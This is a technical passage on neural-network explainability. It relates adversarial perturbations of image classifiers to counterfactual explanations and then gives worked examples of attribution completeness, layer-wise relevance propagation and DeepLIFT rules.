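For photographs, searching for the smallest change usually produces nothing a person can understand. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the changes that DeepFool made to alter GoogLeNet's predictions and found that, on average, their Euclidean length was 0.19% of the image's. In an image whose values are all 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly would be about 0.001 per value, or a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. One such change made the network classify a whale as a turtle, with no visible difference in the image.

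These changes are called adversarial perturbations. They can be very small because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a linear score has 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every input by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.5, which can be enough to alter the prediction. The size of the change needed depends on the data and the network. For two small networks that classify handwritten digits, DeepFool needed changes of 11% and 20%.

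Wachter and colleagues recognised that an adversarial perturbation is a counterfactual "by a different name", but gave two reasons for distinguishing it from a counterfactual explanation. The usual distances favour tiny changes to many pixels, and the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real photographs. *Semantics and explanation* (2020), by Browne and Swift, agrees that the two problems are formally the same. But as *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes, Browne and Swift reject both reasons. An explanation found with a poor distance may be less relevant, but it is still a potential explanation, and attackers can carry out adversarial attacks in the real world. Browne and Swift instead attribute the difference to what the inputs mean, because a person can make sense of an exam score by itself but not a single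 pixel.

This is the more convincing explanation of why the method works for the law student and fails for the whale. The mathematics does not separate the two cases. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and they derive limits on how far apart the solutions can be otherwise.

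An invisible change shows that the network's prediction is fragile in that direction, but it doesn't identify anything in the photograph that a person would count as evidence for a whale. Researchers have tried to find more useful changes by restricting the edits, using a different classifier, or requiring the altered image to look real.

### Allowing only deletion or blur

A mask can create adversarial patterns even though it can only hide what is in the image. Fong and Vedaldi's unrestricted masks contained fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another image they produced sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask whose effect was almost imperceptible, yet it stopped the classifier from recognising a tabby cat.

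The smoothness penalty, coarse mask and random shifts are meant to prevent this. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of methods that delete features, says these devices are key to visually compelling explanations. To test whether they work, Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks into on-or-off regions and applied them to 5,000 images, filling the regions with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly with all three fillings, although the search for masks had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks cover regions that matter, since a pattern tuned to blur would be unlikely to work with noise or a constant colour.

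Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method did poorly on very small objects, because a smooth, coarse mask cannot isolate them. Whatever replaces the masked region can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe", while blurring a seashore leaves much of the evidence in place. They vary the filling at random during training so that the masks cannot depend on one type of filling.

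A more basic limit is that masking can only remove parts of the input. If a network classifies a face as "not smiling", the natural counterfactual is the same face with a smile, which no mask can produce.

### Using robust classifiers

If small changes cannot alter a classifier's predictions, the smallest change that does must be larger and may be visible. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) argues that this kind of robustness is necessary for counterfactuals made by changing pixels directly. Its method limits the total change and searches within that limit for an image of the target class.

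Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that changing the pixels to raise the score of another class generally gives a grainy version of the original image for a standard network, but an image resembling the target class for an adversarially trained one. They also found this resemblance in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, a different technique that adds noise to the inputs. So the effect seems to come from robustness itself and not just from one training method.

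This works well for someone who can choose the classifier. It doesn't help explain a standard classifier already in use, and robust networks often have lower accuracy on ordinary images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier.

Some methods use a robust network to guide the changes to the input when explaining a standard network. *Back to the Feature* (2025), which extends counterfactuals to video, objects that the result then depends on the robust network as well as on the classifier being explained. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) works without a robust network. It uses an attribution map to choose the region to change, removes part of the adversarial gradient, and uses a generative model to keep the image plausible.

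### Keeping the image realistic

Most recent work uses diffusion models, networks that learn to generate images by removing noise. To make a counterfactual, the program adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, then removes it in steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class, while other terms keep it close to the original. The diffusion model helps keep the image realistic.

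The first such method, DiME (2022), was slow because it ran a whole denoising process at every step to give the classifier a clean image. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the clean image in one step, and it edits only the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, such as the top 5% for a smile. The table gives the share of images whose prediction changed. ACE, an earlier method, uses a diffusion model to make adversarial changes more meaningful.

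| Method | Faces: smile or no smile | Driving: go forward or slow down | ImageNet: sorrel horse or zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 90.5% | 0% |
| ACE (L1 version) | 97.6% | 99.9% | 47.0% |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

In the driving scenes, MaskDiME changed the colour of traffic lights, an edit that a person can interpret immediately. Later work has mainly improved speed. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the noise at one level throughout and stop as soon as the prediction changes. They report comparable or better quality at about three times MaskDiME's speed.

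A good explanation must do more than change the prediction. When Guo and colleagues removed the masks but kept the strong guidance from the classifier, the method still changed every smile prediction, but the images contained visible artefacts. Restoring the masks improved their standard realism score from 15.94 to 0.71 (lower is better). They acknowledge that this measure favours methods that leave most pixels unchanged. On a version that corrects for this, MaskDiME's lead over DiME was smaller, at 3.29 against 4.89.

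Guo and colleagues also point out that their edits agree with the classifier's SmoothGrad map, but some agreement is inevitable because the classifier's gradients determine where the method may edit. This dependence on gradients is also a weakness, because on ImageNet noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place. No data set records the correct counterfactual for a photograph, so nobody can measure directly whether the edits show the real reasons for a prediction.

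Definitions have changed along with the methods. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) requires a change to be "semantically meaningful, perceptible yet minimal", which excludes changes nobody can see, even if they are the smallest that alter the prediction. The goal is now to find the smallest change that makes sense to a person, and the generative model largely determines which changes do.

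*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that an edited image may reflect patterns the generator learned from its training data as well as the classifier's decision boundary. For example, if smiling faces in that data usually have narrowed eyes, the generator may narrow the eyes whenever it adds a smile, even if the classifier uses only the mouth. The paper proposes building counterfactuals from causal explanations of the classifier, without a generator. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) instead build the classifier into the generator, so that users can switch recognisable concepts on and off. This removes the need for a separate classifier that works on noisy images, but the explanation then applies to the built-in classifier.

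For a classifier already in use, one can partly check the edit by undoing it piece by piece. If the classifier still predicts "smiling" after the original eyes are restored, the change to the eyes was unnecessary.

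## Why require attributions to sum to the prediction?

A counterfactual shows what would alter a prediction, but it does not divide the existing output among the features. Researchers who want such a division usually require completeness. Let f be the class score, x the input, x′ the baseline and a_i the attribution of feature i. The attribution is complete if

Σ_i a_i = f(x) − f(x′).

In the running example, the output is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the two attributions must add up to 1. The gradient, gradient × input, DeconvNet and occlusion all give (0, 0), so none of them is complete. The attributions (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (3, −2) all add up to 1.

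### One rule with several names

Economists used the rule before machine-learning researchers did, to divide a project's cost among its participants. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* explains that f corresponds to the project's cost for any set of demands, the baseline to zero demand, and the attributions to the participants' bills. If the project costs 100, bills that add up to 90 leave 10 unpaid. The rule is also called "efficiency" in this setting, according to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) traces two popular attribution methods to cost sharing. Integrated gradients come from a method that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, and SHAP comes from the Shapley value.

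The rule is sometimes called "conservation" in work on neural networks. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) starts with the output and passes it down through the network, requiring the total to stay the same at every layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it, so all the current that enters at one end comes out at the other. Conservation is stricter than completeness, which restricts only the total over the input features.

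Shrikumar and colleagues introduced "summation-to-delta" in 2016. Their delta is the difference between a neuron's activation for the actual input and its activation for the baseline. The contributions of the neurons that determine it must add up to that difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced the name "completeness" a year later. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call their version "local accuracy" and write it as

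f(x) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i,

where φ_i is the attribution of feature i and φ_0 is a base value, the output one would expect without knowing any of the features. Subtracting φ_0 from both sides gives the formula for completeness, with φ_0 in place of f(x′).

### What a fixed total is good for

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that completeness gives attributions a unit and a meaningful sign. If the score rises from 0 at the baseline to 7, an attribution of 5 means the feature supplied 5 of the 7 points, and an attribution of −2 means it lowered the score by 2.

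Attributions in the same unit can also be added together. Montavon and colleagues suggest adding the attributions of a pixel's three colour channels, whereas Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest slope. Montavon and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Lapuschkin and colleagues separately added up the attributions inside and outside the box around an object. The two totals measured how much the classifier relied on the object and how much on its surroundings.

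Attributions based on squared slopes also have a total, but it measures how steeply the score changes. Montavon and colleagues note that these squares add up to the squared length of the gradient. For the score S = 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 in the first section, that total is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, while the contributions, 2 and 5, add up to the score, 7.

The case for completeness is strongest when people use the score's numerical value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a model that sets insurance premiums. Suppose one customer's premium is 900 dollars and the baseline customer's is 600. An explanation that lists +250 for past claims and −50 for a good credit record leaves 100 dollars of the difference unexplained. The case is weaker for a classifier that only picks the class with the highest score. If a feature raises every class score by 10, the choice stays the same, but a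 complete attribution of any one score must still include those 10 points.

Attributions also depend on which output they must sum to. Shrikumar and colleagues consider two inputs whose sum passes through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0.5. Raising one input to 100 brings the output almost to 1, so that input gets an attribution of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output is still almost 1, and each gets only 0.25. Each input's attribution therefore shrinks as more inputs provide the same evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by attributing the sum before the sigmoid, where each input gets 100.

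### The sensitivity axiom and a numerical check

Completeness also leads to the sensitivity axiom. Suppose x and x′ differ only in feature j and the outputs differ. Then

a_j = Σ_i a_i = f(x) − f(x′) ≠ 0.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives this argument in a sentence, but the first equality needs the unstated assumption that features still at their baseline values get zero attribution. Lundberg and Lee list a similar condition separately and call it "missingness". Without the assumption, the proof fails. In the running example, a rule that always credits the whole difference to x1 is complete, but it gives x2 nothing when the input moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), even though only x2 changes and the output rises to 1.

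The requirement also gives users a practical way to detect errors. Many complete methods approximate an average over many network runs, and a program may use too few runs or contain a bug. Two forward passes give f(x) and f(x′), and if their difference does not match the sum of the attributions, the attributions are inaccurate. The check misses errors that cancel. For example, if the correct attribution is (0.5, 0.5), a program that returns (0.7, 0.3) passes.

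### Why the definition needs a baseline

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that requiring attributions to sum to f(x), without a baseline, contradicts the dummy axiom, which assigns zero to any feature the function does not depend on. For example, if a function outputs 5 for every input, no feature affects it, so every attribution is 0, but the attributions would have to sum to 5. With a baseline, they have to sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 5 − 5 = 0, so there is no contradiction.

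Real networks contain constants too, in their biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that gradient × input adds up exactly to the output of any ReLU network without biases. For y = 3 · ReLU(2·x1 − x2) at (1, 1), it gives 6 and −3, and the output is 3. When the network has biases b_k, the formula becomes

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂b_k.

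Srinivas and Fleuret keep the second sum as part of the explanation and attribute it to the biases. The running example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), has two biases, both equal to 1. At (1, 1) the ReLU is off, so the inner bias gets 0, the outer bias gets 1 and the features get 0. These attributions sum exactly to the output, but they don't show which feature mattered. A baseline changes what is explained to the difference in output between two inputs. The biases are the same for both, so the features must account for the whole difference.

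*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies using a baseline by arguing that people also assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, it recommends a black image as the baseline, because the score for that image is usually close to zero. The attributions then sum to nearly the whole output, so a reader can almost ignore the baseline when interpreting them.

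The baseline can also be a collection of inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) defines completeness by replacing f(x′) with the average output over such a collection. If the baseline in the running example is (0, 0) half the time and (0.3, 0.2) the other half, the average output is 0.25, so the attributions at (1, 1) must sum to 0.75 instead of 1.

### Zero as the neutral state

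Some definitions don't require a baseline. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) requires the attributions to sum to the output if the method uses no baseline, and to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline if it uses one.

The original form of relevance propagation is of the first kind, since Bach and colleagues divide up f(x) itself. They still compare f(x) with a reference, but the reference is an output value, zero, rather than a particular input. Their classifiers give a positive output when the object is present and a negative one when it is absent, so f = 0 is the point of greatest uncertainty. For a classifier that outputs a probability, they first subtract 0.5.

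What an attribution explains depends on what zero means. If f(x) = 0 means that the model is uncertain, attributions that sum to f(x) explain why it judged the object present rather than being uncertain. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) considers functions that are never negative, where zero means that the object is absent, so the attributions explain why the model judged it present rather than absent. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every additive method needs a reference point, whether or not its description mentions one.

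### Complete but uninformative

Completeness fixes the total of the attributions but not how that total is divided among the pixels. The same 2015 paper by Montavon and colleagues gives two rules that always produce the right total. One credits the entire output to the first pixel of the image, and the other gives every pixel an equal share. Each rule uses only the network's output, so it would produce the same map for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a car with equal scores.

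Bach and colleagues give a less obvious example. Suppose the score is a constant b plus one term t_d for each feature:

f(x) = b + Σ_d t_d.

A rule can divide the score in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign:

R_d = f(x) · |t_d| / Σ_k |t_k|.

Bach and colleagues contrast this with a rule that keeps the sign and divides the constant equally among the V features:

R_d = b/V + t_d.

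Take three features with terms 5, −3 and −2, and a constant of 3. The terms cancel, so the score is 3.

| Feature | Term | Proportional to size | Signed term plus share of constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.9 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.6 | −1 |
| **Total** | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Features 2 and 3 lower the score, but the proportional rule presents them as evidence for the object. If the constant is changed to −3, the score becomes −3, and the proportional rule gives −1.5, −0.9 and −0.6. Feature 1 still raises the score by 5, but it now appears as evidence against the object. The signed rule gives 4, −4 and −3, so every feature keeps its sign.

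The signed rule is better, but it also has a flaw. It gives a feature with zero weight a share of the constant, which breaks the dummy axiom. This is how its attributions can sum to f(x) even when the function is constant.

Researchers have therefore added further conditions. Bach and colleagues suggest that if one neuron contributes more than another to a positive sum on the forward pass, it should not receive a smaller share on the backward pass. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* mentions the ratio of positive to negative scores, and how a pixel's score relates to the pixel's effect on the output. Montavon, Bach and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down every property a meaningful map should have. They argue that, in practice, the choice of algorithm determines whatever the stated conditions leave open.

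### Methods with no reason to add up

A gradient describes the function only near x, so it contains no information about the output at a distant baseline. Its entries also may not have a meaningful sum, because they can have different units. In a model that uses age and income, one slope is in points per year and the other in points per dollar.

The smallest change that alters a prediction need not sum to the output either. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.5, that change lowers each input by 0.75. These are amounts of input, and their total, −1.5, is the change in x1 + x2 needed to alter the prediction.

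The sensitivity axiom concerns the difference between an input and a baseline, and a gradient does not measure that difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects that gradients break the axiom, but its description of the axiom as "a property that all attribution methods should satisfy" is too broad. The objection is fair when someone reads a gradient map as dividing the score among the input features. It also applies to gradient × input, which has an implicit baseline of zero.

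The opposite mistake is to read contributions as slopes. Srinivas and Fleuret apply integrated gradients to a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when neither input is above 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are. The method adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline, here (0, 0), to the input.

| Input | Output | Slopes at the input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
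| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

Srinivas and Fleuret find the first two results counter-intuitive, because the output is more sensitive to x1 at all three points. But the numbers make sense as contributions. x2 accounts for 3 of the 4 units by which the output rises between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and x1's total contribution is still smaller than x2's at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that, in general, no saliency map can be complete and still depend only on the linear piece of the function that contains the input. Describing both the output's sensitivity to each feature and each feature's contribution requires more than one number per feature.

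## How do layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT make the contributions add up?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT both start with a fixed total and pass it back through the network. Layer by layer, they divide all of the share credited to each neuron among its inputs, until they reach the pixels. The pixel contributions therefore add up to the starting total, which is the output itself in LRP and the difference between the output and its value at a baseline in DeepLIFT.

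### Splitting the output neuron by neuron

In LRP, the share credited to a neuron is its relevance, R. Bach and colleagues set the relevance of the output neuron to the class score f(x). Now take any neuron j, whose inputs have activations a_i and weights w_ij. With a bias b_j, the forward pass computes

z_j = Σ_i a_i·w_ij + b_j.

The basic rule gives input i the fraction of R_j that matches its part of z_j:

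R_i←j = (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j.

An input usually feeds several neurons, so its relevance is the sum of what it gets from each, R_i = Σ_j R_i←j.

Without biases, the total stays the same from one layer to the next. To prove this, add up the relevance in the lower layer and change the order of the sums:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j Σ_i R_i←j = Σ_j R_j · (Σ_i a_i·w_ij) / z_j = Σ_j R_j.

The fraction equals 1 because z_j is the sum of the a_i·w_ij. The same argument holds for every layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to f(x). The proof also works for other rules, as long as each neuron's fractions add up to 1.

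As an example, take a network with two hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = 2·h1 − h2,

at the input (1, 2). The forward pass gives h1 = 4, h2 = 1 and y = 7. The output's relevance of 7 splits into 8 for h1 and −1 for h2, and these split again:

| | Relevance | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 8 | 8 · 2/4 = 4 | 8 · 2/4 = 4 |
| h2 | −1 | −1 · (−1)/1 = 1 | −1 · 2/1 = −2 |
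| **Total** | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The unit h2 lowers the output, and x1 lowers h2, so x1 gets a positive share through h2.

### Where the total leaks

With a bias, the inputs of neuron j together get R_j · (1 − b_j/z_j) instead of R_j. Suppose h1 in the example becomes ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 2). Its value drops to 2 and the output to 3. The relevance of h1 is now 4, and each input gets 4 · 2/2 = 4 from it, as before. The features still get 5 and 2, which add up to 7, although the output is 3. The bias accounts for the difference of −4. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading this remainder over the inputs if necessary, although this breaks the dummy axiom.

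Another problem arises when z_j is close to zero. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, then z_j is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 50 and −49. To prevent this, the ε rule adds a small constant ε to z_j, with the same sign as z_j. The inputs of a neuron without a bias then get only |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) of the relevance. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 25 and −24.5, and half of the relevance disappears.

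Bach and colleagues compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 on an ImageNet classifier. The larger value gave coarser maps with less negative relevance. They suggest that ε mostly dampens neurons with a small z_j, where large positive and negative contributions cancel, and that these neurons produce much of the negative relevance. They checked this explanation on only a few images.

### The αβ and γ rules

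The αβ rule avoids small denominators by dividing positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α · (a_i·w_ij)⁺ / Σ_k (a_k·w_kj)⁺ − β · (a_i·w_ij)⁻ / Σ_k (a_k·w_kj)⁻) · R_j,

where ⁺ and ⁻ keep only the positive or negative part. The total stays the same if α − β = 1 and the neuron has contributions of both signs. The γ rule, a later alternative, keeps the form of the basic rule but replaces each weight w with w + γ·w⁺, which strengthens the positive weights.

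The table shows the rules applied to one neuron with a relevance of 2 and three inputs that contribute 6, 2 and −6. The activations are positive. There is no bias, so z_j is also 2.

| Contribution | Basic | ε = 2 | α = 2, β = 1 | γ = 1 | α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| −6 | −6 | −3 | −2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| **Total** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

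The basic rule assigns 6 and −6 to inputs that cancel each other, and over many layers such numbers can make a map noisy. With α = 2 and β = 1, the negative shares never add up to more than half of the positive ones. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, these values give sharp, nice-looking maps. The γ rule varies gradually from the basic rule at γ = 0 towards the last column of the table as γ becomes very large.

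The last column of the table shows the z⁺ rule. Bach and colleagues had left open whether anyone could justify a proportional split mathematically, and a method called deep Taylor decomposition later supplied an argument for this rule in ReLU networks. The method reduces all the positive contributions by the same fraction until z_j reaches zero, the point at which the neuron switches off, then credits each input with the amount removed. In the example, this takes a reduction of one quarter, which removes 1.5 and 0.5, the same shares as in the table.

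But the z⁺ rule can give credit to a feature that has no effect. Take u1 = x1 − x2, u2 = x2 and y = u1 + u2, so y = x1. At (2, 1), u1 and u2 both equal 1 and each gets a relevance of 1. The rule passes all of u1's relevance to x1 and all of u2's to x2, which gives (1, 1). The basic rule gives the correct (2, 0), because the negative share that x2 gets through u1 cancels its positive share through u2. Discarding negative shares also makes signals from different classes converge on nearly the same map, as Sixt and colleagues showed.

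No single rule suits every model, and researchers have had to adapt LRP again for transformers, the networks behind large language models.

### When LRP equals gradient × input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, and Ancona and colleagues credit Kindermans and colleagues with a proof from the same year. Consider the relevance that passes from an output k through the hidden units j to an input i:

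R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / a_j) · (a_j·w_jk / a_k) · R_k.

The activation a_j appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. If R_k starts at a_k, that cancels too, leaving

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij·w_jk,

where the sum runs over the active hidden units. This is the input times the gradient. In the worked example, the gradient at (1, 2) is (5, 1), and multiplying it by the input gives (5, 2), as LRP did.

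The proof depends on four conditions:

- The hidden units are ReLUs, so that an active unit's output equals its z_j. Max-pooling is also allowed if all the relevance goes to the largest input.
- The denominator includes the bias.
- There is no stabiliser, or ε is close to zero.
- The calculation starts from a score without a sigmoid or softmax on top.

The network may therefore have biases, although the total can then leak.

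Ancona and colleagues generalise the result to other units by showing that the ε rule is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with each unit's slope replaced by f(z)/z, followed by multiplication by the input. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is the same as the slope: 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, but the slope is only 0.25. In their experiments, LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoids, and they suspect that these extreme ratios caused this.

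Because of this equivalence, basic LRP also has the saturation problem. In the running example at (1, 1), it assigns all the relevance to the bias outside the ReLU and (0, 0) to the features. The ε, αβ and γ rules don't help, because they also assign no relevance to a unit whose activation is zero.

### DeepLIFT and differences from a baseline

A ReLU that outputs 0 can still matter if it would have output something else at the baseline. DeepLIFT therefore runs the network twice, once on the baseline and once on the actual input, and records how much each neuron's activation changed. Shrikumar and colleagues write this difference as Δ. If C is the contribution of neuron x to the change in neuron t, the multiplier is

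m_x→t = C_x→t / Δx.

A multiplier plays the role of a slope, but over the whole distance from the baseline instead of a tiny step. Multipliers also follow a chain rule:

m_x→t = Σ_j m_x→j · m_j→t,

where j runs over the neurons between x and t. This rule preserves the total. If the contributions to each neuron j add up to Δj, then

Σ_i Δx_i · m_i→t = Σ_j m_j→t · Σ_i Δx_i·m_i→j = Σ_j m_j→t · Δj = Δt.

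Most networks need only two rules to compute the multipliers. In a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight, and the bias cancels in the difference, so it receives no contribution. For a ReLU or another unit with a single input, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. If the input has barely changed, the software uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

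For the running example, the two runs give:

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from z to h is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The weights into z and out of h are all −1, so the multiplier from each feature to y is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Each feature changed by 1, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to the required 1.

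DeepLIFT also avoids the jump that gradient × input makes at thresholds. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, with a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT gives x an attribution of 0.1, which is the change in the output.

Ancona and colleagues show that the Rescale rule, like the ε rule, only requires replacing the slope of each unit during backpropagation, which takes a few lines of code. They also prove that the two rules agree when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and every unit outputs 0 for an input of 0. Biases are therefore the main source of disagreement between LRP and DeepLIFT in a ReLU network with a black baseline. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) presents an R package for both methods and lists several earlier packages for Python.

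The contributions can fail to add up to the output when a network multiplies activations together, as some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (3, 1) the output is 2, but their version of DeepLIFT assigns 2 to each feature, for a total of 4. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a separate rule for products that split the joint effect equally, which assigns 1 to each feature, for a total of 2.

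### Why min(x1, x2) needed another rule

The Rescale rule can give all the credit to one feature when the output depends on both. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as

min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2).

At (5, 2), the ReLU outputs 3 and the network outputs 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both change by 3, so its multiplier is 1. The features contribute 5 and −2 to the ReLU. The network subtracts the ReLU from x1, so x1's total contribution is 5 − 5 = 0 and x2's is 2. But the output would be 0 if either feature were 0, so x1 does matter.

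The rule wrongly treats x2's effect on the ReLU as fixed at −2. That effect exists only because x1 has switched the unit on. If x1 were 0, changing x2 from 0 to 2 would leave the ReLU at 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the change in a unit's input into a positive part Δ⁺ and a negative part Δ⁻, then measures the effect of each part both with and without the other. If z0 is the unit's input at the baseline, the positive part gets

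½ · [f(z0 + Δ⁺) − f(z0)] + ½ · [f(z0 + Δ⁻ + Δ⁺) − f(z0 + Δ⁻)],

and the negative part gets the same expression with Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ exchanged. Here z0 = 0, Δ⁺ = 5 and Δ⁻ = −2:

- Adding 5 raises the ReLU's output by 5 if the −2 is absent and by 3 if it is present. The average is 4.
- Adding −2 lowers the output by 0 if the 5 is absent and by 2 if it is present. The average is −1.

After the subtraction, x1 gets 5 − 4 = 1 and x2 also gets 1, so the two features share the output equally. These are the Shapley values of the two parts because they are averaged over both orders. In the running example, both features lower the ReLU's input, so there is no positive part and the answer remains (0.5, 0.5).

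RevealCancel can also assign nonzero contributions when a unit's output doesn't change. Suppose a ReLU with z0 = 0 gets a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −4. Its output stays at 0, and the Rescale rule gives both parts 0, while RevealCancel gives them 1.5 and −1.5. This is useful if the two parts are real evidence that cancels, but Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale when activity below a unit's threshold is only noise.

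### Same function, different attributions

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects that the attributions from LRP and DeepLIFT depend on how a network is built. It proposes an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two networks that give the same output for every input to have the same attributions. A large network can often represent one function with many different sets of weights, and the random start of training may determine which set it ends up with, so the explanation should not depend on the set.

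The paper's counterexample uses the network from the DeconvNet section, here called A, and a second one:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

They compute the same function, because their internal values differ only when x1 is below 1, where both output 0. At (3, 1), both output 1.

With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives networks A and B different attributions. In network A, the input of the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The features contribute 3 and −1 to that input, and halving these gives (1.5, −0.5). In network B, the last ReLU has a multiplier of 1. The unit ReLU(x1 − 1) rises from 0 to 2 while its input rises by 3, so its multiplier is 2/3. The attributions are therefore 3 · 2/3 = 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.

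| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, as given in the paper | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule with biases in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Both DeepLIFT results add up to 1, but they differ because some of the change in x1 only serves to overcome the threshold of 1. Network A applies the threshold after combining the features, so the rule reduces both contributions, whereas Network B applies it to x1 alone, so only x1's contribution shrinks. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold for ratios of differences. It does hold in a single chain of units, because the intermediate differences cancel, so the problem arises only where several inputs meet.

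The paper's values for LRP come from a version that leaves the biases out of the denominators. The basic rule, which includes them, gives (3, −1) for both networks, because it equals gradient × input and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. The objection therefore applies to some versions of LRP but not to the basic one. The basic rule's attributions, however, sum to 2, while the output is 1.

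A defender of these methods can reply that someone may want to explain the internal computation itself. Bach and colleagues designed LRP to reflect the messages that pass between neurons during classification. On that view, networks A and B deserve different attributions because they apply the threshold in different places. This argument is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know which units do what, but much weaker for a person affected by the decision. If two networks treated every loan applicant identically, a bank could hardly justify giving different reasons depending on which network it had installed.

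### How the methods did in their first tests

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on handwritten digits by flipping pixels. Their ReLU network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units each and was 99.2% accurate. Blank pixels had the value −1 and ink the value 1, and flipping a pixel changed its sign. For about a thousand threes and a thousand fours, they flipped pixels in order of relevance and recorded the network's average prediction for the correct digit.

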